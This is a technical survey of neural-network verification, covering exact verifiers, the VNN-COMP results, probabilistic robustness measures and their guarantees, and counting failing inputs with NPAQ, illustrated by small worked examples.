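# Probabilistic and quantitative verification of neural networks against adversarial perturbations

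## Adversarial perturbations and exact deterministic verification

Neural network verification aims to prove statements about how a trained neural network behaves on a whole set of inputs, including untested ones. Most of the work concerns small changes to one input, such as a few altered pixels or noise in a sensor reading. Deterministic verification seeks either a proof that no allowed change makes the network fail or a concrete change that does. Quantitative, or probabilistic, verification aims to describe how large a share of the allowed changes makes the network fail. Quantitative methods use the vocabulary of the deterministic problem and many of its algorithms, so this report covers the deterministic problem first.

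A classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, scores each class on a fixed list, and predicts the class with the highest score. A neural network computes these scores in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds constants, and the network applies a simple nonlinear function between these linear steps. The usual choice in this literature is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The unit's input z is called its preactivation. Fixing the sign of every preactivation makes the network a single linear function, and nearly every method below exploits this.

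The margin score shows whether the prediction has changed. It is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes, so it turns negative once another class overtakes the correct one. More generally, a property is any condition that the output must meet. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025), a paper on probabilistic verification, treats properties that amount to one linear inequality on the outputs. It folds that inequality into the network's last layer, which leaves a single function f whose sign shows whether the property holds.

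The perturbation set contains all the changed inputs that the analyst allows. It is usually an Lp ball, which contains all inputs within a distance ε of the original, measured in the Lp norm. (This p is unrelated to the failure probability p in later sections.) The L∞ norm measures the largest change to any single coordinate, so an L∞ ball of radius 2/255 around an image lets every colour value move by up to two steps on the usual 255-step scale. The L2 norm measures ordinary straight-line distance.

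An adversarial example is an input inside the perturbation set that violates the property. Szegedy and colleagues drew wide attention to these examples in 2013, when they found that changes too small for a person to notice could make image classifiers err. The standard way to look for adversarial examples is a gradient attack. The attacker computes the gradient of the margin score with respect to the input, takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score, moves the point back into the ball if it has left, and repeats. Attackers usually run this procedure, called projected gradient descent (PGD), from many random starting points.

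Deterministic verification aims to establish whether a property holds for *every* x in the perturbation set. A successful attack disproves the property, since anyone can run the network on the adversarial example and check the output, but showing that the property holds requires a proof, not just a failed attack. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false statement, and complete if it always reaches a verdict in finite time. A sound but incomplete verifier must return "unknown" when it finds neither a proof nor a counterexample.

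### A network with two inputs

The following network is small enough to check by hand, and it will serve as the example throughout:

f(x) = 1.8 − ReLU(x1 + x2)

Here x = (x1, x2) is the perturbation, so the unperturbed input corresponds to x = (0, 0), where the score is 1.8. The perturbation set is the square [−1, 1]², an L∞ ball of radius 1, and a negative score is a failure.

The exact verdict is "fails" because x1 + x2 reaches its maximum of 2 on the square at the corner (1, 1), where the score is 1.8 − 2 = −0.2. For a general radius ε, the largest sum is 2ε, so the lowest score is 1.8 − 2ε. This is zero at ε = 0.9, which does not count as a failure, and negative for any larger ε, so the boundary in the L∞ norm is 0.9. In the L2 norm, the boundary is instead 1.8/√2, about 1.27, because the nearest point on the line x1 + x2 = 1.8 is (0.9, 0.9).

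Whether a gradient attack succeeds here depends on where it starts. Where x1 + x2 is positive, the gradient of f is (−1, −1), and descending it leads to a failing point near the corner (1, 1). Where the sum is negative, which is half the square, the ReLU outputs zero, the gradient vanishes, and the attack stays where it started. An attack that tries only one starting point can therefore miss the failure.

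The verdict "fails" would be the same if the whole square failed, although in fact only 0.5% of it does.

### How verifiers reach a verdict

Thirteen verifiers entered the 2026 VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition. Judging by their descriptions in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), most combine the same few ideas.

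One of these is to give the problem to a general-purpose solver. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver looks for values that make a logical formula about numbers true. For the example, the formula requires that x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, that y equal x1 + x2 if this sum is nonnegative and 0 otherwise, and that 1.8 − y be negative. The solver returns "satisfiable" with the assignment x1 = x2 = 1. A result of "unsatisfiable" would have proved that the property holds. The verifier NeuralSAT follows the design of such solvers. It tries out signs for the preactivations, uses bounds on the network to detect when a partial choice of signs is impossible, and records the conflict to avoid repeating it.

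Mixed-integer programming encodes the same choice with a variable a that may only be 0 or 1. If the preactivation z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, four linear inequalities describe y = ReLU(z) exactly:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and a = 0 forces y = 0. An optimiser then minimises the margin score subject to these constraints. Both encodings are exact and grow with the number of ReLUs whose sign is uncertain. The team behind α,β-CROWN, the winning verifier in 2025 and 2026, uses the mixed-integer form only for its smaller networks.

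Linear bound propagation gives up exactness for speed. It encloses the network's output between two linear functions of the input, and to do so it needs a linear enclosure of each ReLU. If l ≥ 0 the unit passes z through unchanged, and if u ≤ 0 it always outputs zero, so neither case calls for an approximation. When l < 0 < u the unit is unstable, and two straight lines enclose it:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1

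The upper line is the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u). To bound the score from below, the verifier works backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with its upper line when its coefficient is negative and with its lower line when the coefficient is positive. After the first layer, this gives a linear lower bound aᵀx + b. Its minimum over an L∞ ball of radius ε around x0 is aᵀx0 + b minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of a. The slopes α can be chosen freely, and α,β-CROWN tunes them by gradient ascent to make the final bound as high as possible. The computation consists mostly of matrix products, so it suits graphics processors well, as Wang and Tsiotras note.

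In the example, l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is z/2 + 1 and the bound is f(x) ≥ 0.8 − (x1 + x2)/2. The bound's minimum over the square is −0.2, which equals the true minimum because the line touches the ReLU at z = 2, where the worst case occurs. A negative lower bound alone does not show that the network fails, so one must still evaluate f at (1, 1).

With a second ReLU the looseness appears. Take

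g(x) = 2.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

on the same square. The two ReLUs together never exceed 2, so g is at least 0.5 everywhere and the property holds. Linear bound propagation replaces them by (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 and (x1 − x2)/2 + 1, which add up to x1 + 2. The resulting bound is g(x) ≥ 0.5 − x1, with a minimum of −0.5. No counterexample exists, the bound is negative, and the verifier has to return "unknown".

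Other methods enclose the outputs in geometric shapes. Zonotopes, which are the images of a cube under a linear map followed by a shift, are a common choice because a linear layer turns one zonotope exactly into another and only the ReLUs lose precision. The reasoning is the same as with linear bounds. As *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains in general terms, the shape contains every output that the network can produce, so a property that holds for the whole shape must hold for the network. These methods are incomplete because a property can hold for every output of the network and still fail elsewhere in the shape.

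Branch and bound fixes this by splitting the problem into cases and bounding each one separately. For g, the first split is on the sign of x1 + x2. If the sum is negative, the first ReLU is zero and the second is at most 2, so the bound rises to 0.5, which proves the property in this case. If the sum is nonnegative, the first ReLU equals x1 + x2 exactly, but the chord over the second still leaves a bound of −0.5, so this case needs another split, on the sign of x1 − x2. If x1 − x2 is also nonnegative, the ReLUs add up to 2x1, and if it is negative, they add up to x1 + x2. Neither expression exceeds 2, so the bound is 0.5 in both cases, which completes the proof.

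With k unstable ReLUs there are at most 2^k sign patterns, and the network is linear within each pattern, so a linear program can settle each one exactly. The method is therefore complete for ReLU networks in principle. In practice, much depends on which unit is split next. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that estimate the effect of a split before committing to it, and shows that FSB, one of the best current rules, is a special case. A verifier can also split the input region instead of the preactivations, which works well for small networks with few inputs. Wang and Tsiotras, citing earlier work by Bunel and colleagues, report that splitting preactivations is considerably more efficient for large networks, especially those with many inputs.

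### What NP-completeness implies

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network satisfies a property is NP-complete when linear inequalities describe the inputs and outputs. Membership in NP means that whenever the property fails, there is a short certificate of the failure that a computer can check quickly. Completeness means that a fast algorithm for this problem would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, including the satisfiability of logical formulas. So unless P = NP, no complete verifier runs in polynomial time on all networks. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives this hardness as the reason verifiers are usually sound but incomplete on large networks.

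The theorem concerns the worst case, so it is a poor guide to how hard any particular instance is. One VNN-COMP benchmark, a set of related test problems, encodes random logical formulas with up to 100 variables as ReLU networks with one hidden layer, so that each network can fail exactly when its formula is satisfiable. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that three verifiers solved all 100 instances and a fourth, PyRAT, solved 59. These results don't contradict the theorem, because random formulas of this size are not the hardest that exist.

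A more practical example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft to prevent collisions. Each network has 300 ReLUs, which gives 2^300 sign patterns by a naive count. When researchers first verified the networks, runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers each solved all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. They used better bounds to rule out nearly all the patterns without enumerating them.

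### How far deterministic verifiers reach

VNN-COMP has run every year since 2020. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a verifier solves it by proving the property or producing a counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses 150 points, which discourages guessing.

In 2026 the main track held 3,373 instances from 24 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 93.8%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built over two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and which solved 3,108. Ladner and colleagues also report on SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline that runs a gradient attack, then computes linear bounds, and gives up if neither settles the instance. It solved 1,551, or 46%. It found 1,007 counterexamples,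 not far short of the winner, but only 544 proofs. Finding failures is often easy, in other words, and the heavier machinery earns its keep on the proofs. (Part of the gap is coverage, since SuperSimple registered results on 17 benchmarks and the winner on 24.)

The 2025 winner solved 2,575 of 2,699 instances, or 95.4%. The main track in 2026 added several benchmarks that had been optional in 2025, including vision transformers and an object detector, so the lower share in 2026 does not indicate a decline. The overall figures for both years somewhat overstate the field's progress, because 1,080 instances come from a single benchmark of small sentence classifiers, with 30 inputs and 128 hidden units each. Without that benchmark, the 2025 share drops to 92.3%.

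Individual benchmarks are more informative than the total. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on seven of them.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input dimensions | Solved | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 2026 |
| CORA, fully connected image classifiers | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 152 of 180 | 2026 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 | 2026 |
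| TinyImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 | 2025 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 | 2025 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | up to about 150,000 | 18 of 18 | 2025 |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 6 of 6 | 2025 |

A network's size alone is a poor predictor of whether it can be verified. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet the winner settled every VGG-16 instance, some of which allow changes to only a single pixel. The transformers' proposers shrank them to two or three layers and three attention heads to make verification feasible. All six Collins Aerospace answers were counterexamples, so they don't show that anyone can prove a property over a million inputs.

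These shares are also not the probability of verifying an arbitrary image, because the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks were deliberately filtered for hard cases. They exclude images that basic linear bounds could already verify and, for the transformers, also images on which a gradient attack with 1,000 restarts succeeded.

The benchmark that Konstantin Kaulen contributed in 2026 gives a less selective measurement. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each of six convolutional networks, with a cutoff of 1,000 seconds per image, and 2,994 of the 60,000 runs (4.99%) ended without a verdict. On the worst network the share was 14.33%. All six had gone through certified training, which makes robustness easier to prove but lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one of the networks trained for radius 8/255 classified 57.19% of the test images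 correctly and was proved robust on 35.49%. At least for images, verification may now be limited more by the shortage of networks that are both accurate and robust than by the verifier.

Verifiers can also be unsound in practice, because software has bugs. One 2025 benchmark consisted of 50 instances with deliberately hidden counterexamples that gradient attacks tend to miss. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in all 50, but NeuralSAT wrongly certified 12 instances and CORA, another entrant, 18.

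Rounding also causes problems, because many verifiers use exact real numbers in their analysis while the network runs in finite-precision arithmetic. Kaulen and colleagues found cases where the same counterexample violated the property on one machine and satisfied it on another. For 2026 the organisers fixed one reference version of the software that runs the networks and required the counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly. This makes the judging reproducible, but rounding can still affect the result for inputs very near the boundary. In the longer term, the organisers want to require verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

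## The failure probability and the kinds of claim made about it

Quantitative verification replaces the deterministic verdict with a statement about a number, which requires one extra ingredient: an input distribution D, which assigns probabilities to the perturbed inputs. The failure probability p is the probability that an input X drawn from D violates the property. With f as the margin score,

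p = P(f(X) < 0) = ∫ I(x) D(x) dx,

where I(x) is 1 if f(x) < 0 and 0 otherwise, and D(x) is the density of D at x. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, framed verification as an integral of this kind because they wanted a measure that stays informative once a counterexample exists. When D is uniform over the perturbation set around one input, p is simply the failing share of the set's volume. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, call this share the adversarial density.

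In the example, the failing inputs satisfy x1 + x2 > 1.8. They form a right triangle at the corner (1, 1) whose short sides have length 0.2, so its area is 0.02. The square has area 4, which gives p = 0.02/4 = 0.005, or one perturbation in 200. For the same network, p changes with the distribution. Under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1/3 in each coordinate, it falls to about 0.00007.

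Many papers report the complement, 1 − p, under the name probabilistic robustness. *PRBench* (2025) and Zhao's *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) define it as the probability that a random perturbation leaves the prediction unchanged, and interpret it as the long-run share of such perturbations among independent draws. For the example it is 0.995. Because the comparison is with the original prediction rather than the true label, a network that gives an image the same wrong label with and without noise scores 1.

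The failure probability also does not measure how badly a network fails, because a score of −0.01 counts as much as a score of −100. Zhao lists alternatives that track severity, such as the conditional value at risk, which is the average loss over a chosen share of the worst perturbations, such as the worst 1%. In the example, the worst 1% have an average score of about −0.011, although the highest score among them is positive, at 0.083.

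### The share of failures and the distance to the nearest one

Worst-case research often measures the minimum adversarial perturbation, the smallest radius at which failures appear. In the example, failures appear at every L∞ radius above 0.9. Ranking networks by this distance can give the opposite order from ranking them by p, the share of perturbations that cause failures at a fixed radius.

Baluta and colleagues illustrate this with two classifiers, f1 and f2, around the same input. The nearest failure of f1 is farther away than that of f2, so f1 looks more robust by minimum perturbation. But f1 fails on most points within distance ε of the input, and f2 does not. For example, if f1 is right within 0.7ε of a two-dimensional input and wrong everywhere beyond, while f2 is wrong only in a 10-degree wedge that starts 0.1ε from the input, then f1 fails on 51% of the disc of radius ε and f2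 on less than 3%. The difference matters for a smoothed classifier, which outputs the class that the original network most often gives under random noise. The smoothed version of f1 misclassifies the input and that of f2 classifies it correctly, so Baluta and colleagues recommend using the density of failures to choose which network to smooth.

In high dimensions the gap can be far larger, because nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so a network that is correct everywhere within an L2 distance of 0.99ε from the image could still fail on all but about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the ε-ball's volume. The opposite case, a tiny p with a failure close by, is the worrying one for security, because an attacker searches for failures instead of drawing perturbations at random.

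Baluta and colleagues also define a quantity that combines share and distance. Adversarial hardness is the largest radius at which the adversarial density stays below a threshold θ. For the example at a radius r above 0.9, the failing triangle has short sides of length 2r − 1.8, so

p(r) = (2r − 1.8)² / (8r²) = ½ (1 − 0.9/r)².

Setting this equal to θ = 0.01 gives a hardness of about 1.048, roughly 16% larger than the radius at which failures begin. With θ = 0.001 the hardness drops to 0.942, and it approaches that radius, 0.9, as θ goes to zero.

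In practice the measured hardness also depends on the test. Baluta and colleagues take the largest radius at which their tester returns "yes", with θ = 0.001 and a tolerance η = 0.001. Such a tester may return "yes" for any p up to θ + η, so the result in the example could be anywhere between 0.942 and 0.961. More fundamentally, the definition assumes that density rises with the radius, which need not be true. Take a network with one input variable that fails only on perturbations between 0.5 and 0.6. Its density is 8.3% at radius 0.6 but below 1% at every radius beyond 5, so there is no largest radius with a density below 1%.

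### Four sources of randomness

The meaning of a failure probability, such as 0.005, depends on what is random. In this literature, that can be any of four things.

| What is random | What 0.005 means |
|---|---|
| Noise on one fixed input | One perturbation of this input in 200 fails |
| The input, drawn from the data | The failure rate over the whole data distribution is one in 200 |
| The network's weights | One joint draw of weights and input in 200 fails |
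| The verifier's own samples | At most one run of the verifier in 200 gives a wrong verdict |

Noise on one input is the most common choice, and the example uses it. Papers that follow it usually assume the noise has zero probability outside the perturbation set, an assumption that *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) makes explicit. The resulting p applies only to that one image.

Zhao defines total statistical robustness as the probability that a network's prediction stays the same when noise is added to an input drawn from the data distribution. This average does not show how failures are spread across inputs. An overall failure rate of 0.005 could come from a network with p = 0.005 at every input, or from one with p = 0.5 at 1% of inputs and no failures elsewhere.

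Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, draw two inputs x and x′ from the data instead of adding artificial noise, and consider only pairs within distance ε of each other. For these pairs, the distance between the outputs must be at most k times the distance between the inputs, with probability at least 1 − θ. (They write δ for the radius and ε for the allowed failure probability.) This property has the advantage of counting only pairs likely to occur in reality. But two independent draws are almost never close together when inputs have thousands of dimensions, so for images the property would cover only a very small fraction of the pairs the data can produce.

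Some properties involve no perturbation. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) treats fairness as one such property. The random input is a job or credit applicant, and the property is that the approval rate for disadvantaged applicants is at least some fraction, such as 0.8, of the rate for advantaged ones.

Bayesian neural networks have random weights because they keep a probability distribution over weights instead of one fixed set. Other networks add noise to a layer each time they run. The method of Baluta and colleagues covers both, provided that evaluations are independent, because each trial can then draw a new network along with a new input. The failure probability p is therefore an average over both networks and inputs. A value of 0.005 could mean that every network fails on 0.5% of inputs, or that one network in 200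 fails on all of them.

The randomness in the verifier's samples is unrelated to the network. Rerunning a sampling verifier with a new random seed may change its estimate, but not the failure probability p. Taking more samples can make the allowed error probability δ arbitrarily small, also without changing p.

### Four kinds of claim

The strongest claim about p is an interval that certainly contains it. The linear bounds from the previous section provide one. In the example, f(x) ≥ 0.8 − (x1 + x2)/2, so an input can fail only if x1 + x2 > 1.6. Inputs satisfying this condition make up 2% of the square, so p ≤ 0.02. For the lower bound, ReLU(z) ≥ z gives f(x) ≤ 1.8 − (x1 + x2), so every input with x1 + x2 > 1.8 must fail, and p ≥ 0.005. The interval [0.005, 0.02] involves no sampling or confidence level. Boetius and colleagues narrow such intervals by branch and bound. The more recent *Probabilistic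 Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes a guaranteed range for 1 − p by finding safe and unsafe parts of the input space.

A weaker claim is an estimate that lies within a stated error of p with confidence 1 − δ. In *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) estimate the number of inputs with a given property to within a chosen factor. With a factor of 1.1 and δ = 0.01, if p = 0.005, the estimate would fall between 0.00455 and 0.0055 in at least 99% of runs. Other methods bound the difference between the estimate and p, which is a much weaker guarantee when p is small. For example, an estimate within ±0.01 cannot distinguish p = 0.005 from p = 0. An estimate within a factor of 1.1 must be zero if there are no failures and positive if there are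 any, so it also answers the deterministic question of whether any failure exists, with confidence 1 − δ. Such estimates are therefore hard to compute.

Often the analyst only needs to know whether p is acceptably small. The claim is then a "yes" or "no" on a threshold. Baluta, Chua and colleagues require that

- if p ≤ θ, the verifier answers "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ;
- if p > θ + η, it answers "no" with probability at least 1 − δ.

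Either answer is allowed when the failure probability is between θ and θ + η. The verifier samples inputs and compares the observed share of failures with a cut-off to determine its answer.

A confidence of 99% (δ = 0.01) means that the test errs on a given network in at most 1% of repeated runs. It is not the probability that a certified network is safe, which also depends on how many of the tested networks are bad. If an analyst tests 1,000 networks that all have p above θ + η, on average up to 10 of them will get a "yes", and all of these verdicts will be wrong.

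The weakest claim is an estimate with only asymptotic justification. Webb and colleagues use a rare-event method whose estimate approaches the true p as the number of samples and simulation steps grows, but they give no error bound for a finite run. Baluta, Chua and colleagues name this missing bound as the main difference from their own work. Such an estimate can still be accurate, and any failing input the method finds is a genuine counterexample.

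The usual terms for these differences are "sound" and "probably sound". Boetius and colleagues use "sound" in the deterministic sense and call a verifier "probably sound" if its proofs are valid with a probability fixed in advance. Baluta, Chua and colleagues, however, call their tester sound although it may err with probability δ. Wang and Tsiotras prove that their branch-and-bound algorithm is sound and complete, but in their experiments they approximate the necessary probabilities by random sampling, so the program as run is only probably sound.

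Rounding weakens even intervals that are meant to hold with certainty, as it does deterministic proofs. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of floating-point operations on the machine running them, and used these networks to mislead every verifier they tested.

### Two meanings of 99.99%

*PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reports certificates with "at least a 99.99% confidence". Its theorem uses linear bounds on the margin score to derive a lower bound, γ, on the probability that the score stays positive under random noise. The 99.99% is a value of γ, so it means that p is at most 0.0001. The theorem involves no sampling, and the bound on p holds with certainty for the assumed noise. In the example, the same 2% triangle as above gives γ = 0.98, which *PROVEN* would call a confidence of 98%.

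Wang and Tsiotras also report a confidence above 1 − 10⁻⁴ (again 99.99%) for nearly all their problems. But the property they verify is that the score stays positive with probability at least 0.95, so p may be as large as 0.05, and the confidence refers to the random samples used to reach the verdict. Their certificate allows up to 500 failing perturbations in 10,000, compared with one in 10,000 for the first certificate, and also has a chance of up to one in 10,000 of being wrong.

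Some of the phrasing in *PROVEN* adds to the confusion. For a small network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the worst-case method certifies an average radius of 0.02722, and the probabilistic method certifies 0.04394, which is 61.4% larger. The theorem behind the larger radius shows that random noise of that size makes a given competing class overtake the original one with probability at most 0.0001. Adversarial examples may well exist at that radius. But Weng and colleagues describe this kind of gain as the result of "giving up 0.01% confidence", and elsewhere write that at least 99.99% of the computed radius is certified. A reader could easily conclude from this wording that no adversarial example exists within 0.04394, apart from a 0.01% chance of error.

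### Zero failure probability and the tolerance band

The failure probability p can be zero even when a counterexample exists, so Webb and colleagues are only nearly right to equate p = 0 with a formally verified network. Their definition counts a tie between two classes as a violation, so a score of exactly zero is a failure. The example therefore has exactly one failing input at radius 0.9, the corner (0.9, 0.9). A single point has no area, so p = 0 under the uniform distribution.

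If failure is defined by the strict condition f(x) < 0, a ReLU network under a uniform distribution cannot have p = 0 when failing inputs exist. The network is continuous, so every failing input has other failing inputs all around it, and enough of these lie inside the ball to have positive volume. This argument holds only if the distribution gives some probability to every part of the ball. For example, if the noise changes only x1 and leaves x2 at zero, the sum x1 + x2 never exceeds 1, so p = 0 even though the failing triangle still exists.

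On digital images the perturbation set is finite, so under a uniform distribution p = 0 rules out failures. But p can be positive and extremely small. At radius 2/255, each of the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image can take up to five levels, so a single failing image may contribute only about 10⁻²¹⁴⁷ to p, and random sampling would almost certainly miss it. An algorithm may also report zero by convention. The one by Webb and colleagues returns 0 once its running estimate falls below a preset minimum, because otherwise it would never stop on a network with no failures.

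With θ = 0.004 and η = 0.002, the example's p of 0.005 lies inside the tolerance band, so the guarantee permits a "yes" to "is p at most 0.004?" even though the true answer is no. Two runs with different seeds may also disagree without either violating the guarantee. A "yes" is therefore evidence that p ≤ θ + η, not that p ≤ θ.

Baluta, Chua and colleagues themselves draw a conclusion slightly stronger than their guarantee supports. They tested PixelDP, an image classifier that adds random noise inside the network, with θ and η both at 0.01. From the "yes" verdicts they conclude that fewer than 1% of perturbations are adversarial at five times the radius PixelDP certifies. Their stated guarantee rules out only densities above θ + η, which is 2%. An analyst who needs p ≤ 0.01 should choose values of θ and η that add up to 0.01.

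Verifiers that compute intervals guaranteed to contain p need no tolerance, but they may never reach a decision when p exactly equals θ, because an upper bound can approach p without ever reaching it. The algorithm of Wang and Tsiotras avoids this in theory, because its lower and upper bounds meet after finitely many splits. The bounds meet only if the probability of each case is computed exactly. If the probabilities are estimated from random samples instead, values of p very close to θ are again hard to decide.

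## Counting the failing inputs

When the perturbation set is finite, as it is for digital images, p under the uniform distribution is the number of failing inputs divided by the size of the set, so computing p exactly means counting those inputs. A deterministic verifier can stop at the first failing input it finds, but a counter must account for all of them, and there may be far too many to list.

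The complexity class for such problems is #P (read "sharp P"). A problem in #P is to count the solutions to an NP problem rather than decide whether one exists. A problem is #P-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem in #P, and #P-complete if it is also in #P.

Counting the failing inputs is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist, because some exist exactly when the count is above zero. It can also be much harder. For example, a single neuron might output 1 when a weighted sum of its input bits exceeds a threshold. To decide whether any input makes it output 1, we only need to check the input with the largest sum, which has 1 for each bit with a positive weight and 0 for the rest. Counting all the inputs that make it output 1 is a form of the knapsack counting problem, which is #P-complete.

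### From a formula to a network

Baluta and colleagues proved in 2019 that counting is #P-hard even for binarized neural networks, in which every weight and every neuron's output is +1 or −1. The proof starts from a Boolean formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF), which is an AND of clauses, each an OR of variables or negated variables. An example is

(a or b) and (not a or c).

The network takes one input per variable, +1 for true and −1 for false. Each clause becomes a neuron that sums the clause's variables, with weight −1 for the negated ones. In a clause with m terms, the sum is −m if every term is false and larger otherwise, so the neuron outputs +1 when the sum exceeds −m. Here the two neurons test whether a + b > −2 and whether −a + c > −2. A final neuron adds the outputs of the n clause neurons and outputs 1 only if the total is n, meaning every clause is true.

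The network therefore outputs 1 on exactly the assignments that satisfy the formula, here 4 of the 8. If an output of 1 counts as a failure, then p = 0.5, and multiplying p by 8 gives the number of solutions. Valiant showed in 1979 that counting the solutions of CNF formulas is #P-complete, so counting failing inputs is at least as hard.

### Additive and multiplicative error

This hardness seems to conflict with the fact that anyone can estimate p by drawing random inputs and recording the share that fail. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate is within ±a of p with confidence 1 − δ after

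N = ln(2/δ) / (2a²)

samples. For a = 0.01 and δ = 0.01 this is about 26,500, whatever the size of the network or the number of inputs.

The two facts are compatible because this error is additive. Suppose p = 10⁻¹². The chance that 26,500 samples include even one failure is about one in 38 million, so the estimate will almost certainly be zero. Zero is within 0.01 of the truth, so the guarantee holds. But it is useless as an estimate of the *count*, because with 60 binary input variables, about 1.15 million of the roughly 1.15 × 10¹⁸ possible inputs would fail.

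A multiplicative guarantee, which puts the estimate within a constant factor of p, takes far more samples. For a relative error r, a standard bound requires 3 ln(2/δ)/(r²p) samples. For r = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and p = 10⁻¹², that is 1.6 × 10¹⁵ samples, which would take about 50 years at a million per second. A network built from a formula with 100 variables and one solution has an even smaller p, 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

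An estimate of p with small relative error also shows whether any input fails, and for networks built from logical formulas, that means deciding satisfiability. Baluta and colleagues point out that no algorithm, even a randomized one, can therefore guarantee such an estimate in polynomial time in general unless NP = RP, where RP is the class of problems that fast randomized algorithms solve with errors on one side only. This obstacle arises only when p is small. If the analyst already knows that p is at least 1%, an additive error of 0.1 percentage points is also a relative error of at most 10%, so ordinary sampling gives both guarantees.

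### How NPAQ counts

Baluta and colleagues' tool NPAQ gets a multiplicative guarantee by replacing blind sampling with a SAT solver, a program that searches for solutions to Boolean formulas.

It first turns every neuron of a binarized network into a constraint of the form "at least k of these are true". In one of the paper's examples, a neuron with three inputs, a bias and a normalisation step outputs +1 when x1 + x2 + x3 ≥ −0.87, where each x is +1 or −1. With 0/1 variables instead, their sum must be at least 1.065. The sum is a whole number, so at least two of the three must be 1. The property also becomes a constraint. For robustness, the input must differ from the original image in at most a set number of pixels, and the predicted class must differ from the original one.

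NPAQ then converts these constraints to CNF with small sorting circuits. To test whether at least two inputs are 1, a circuit sorts the inputs with the 1s first and checks the second position. The formula grows only linearly with the network, but the circuits add auxiliary variables, which can change the number of solutions. The constraint x1 + x3 ≥ 2 has one solution, in which both variables are 1. Its circuit has an extra output that may take either value, so the converted formula has two solutions.

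Most uses of SAT solvers can ignore this, because they only need the original and converted formulas to be satisfiable in the same cases. Counting needs a stronger condition, which Baluta and colleagues call equi-witnessability:

- every solution of the original extends to at least one solution of the converted formula;
- every solution of the converted formula, restricted to the original variables, solves the original.

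Under these conditions, the number of *distinct* restrictions equals the original count. Joining formulas with AND preserves these conditions, provided that the formulas share no auxiliary variables. NPAQ can therefore convert each neuron separately and count over the input variables alone.

The counting step uses random hashing. The counter picks a random subset of the input variables and flips a coin to decide whether an odd or even number of them must be on. Any given solution satisfies this parity constraint with probability ½, so each added constraint halves the number of solutions on average. After m constraints, the remaining solutions are those in one random bucket out of 2^m. Once the bucket is small enough, the SAT solver lists the solutions in it, and the counter multiplies their number by 2^m to estimate the total.

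With the 1.15 million failing inputs above, 15 constraints leave about 35 of them. If the solver finds 37, the estimate is 37 × 32,768, or about 1.21 million, which is 5% too high. The bucket's size varies only moderately, because any two solutions satisfy a parity constraint independently of each other. Repeating the procedure with new constraints and taking the median makes a large error less likely.

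The SAT solver finds the 37 failing inputs by directed search, so the method detects failures that random samples would miss. The search can take exponential time in the worst case, which is consistent with the hardness result.

### What NPAQ measured

Baluta and colleagues trained 84 networks with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters, some on MNIST digits reduced to 10 × 10 black-and-white pixels and others on census records. They derived 1,056 formulas from these networks, and NPAQ solved 1,025 of them (97.1%) within 24 hours each. The guarantee was only that each estimate would be within a factor of 1.8 of the true count, with 80% confidence. In a test on three formulas, tightening the factor to 1.1 made NPAQ take about 16 times as long.

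The most accurate of four architectures, at 88%, misclassified on average 13% of the images with at most two flipped pixels and 39% of those with exactly five. The least accurate, at 76%, misclassified 11% and 22%. (For the more accurate network, 17 of the 30 five-pixel counts timed out, so its 39% rests on the other 13.)

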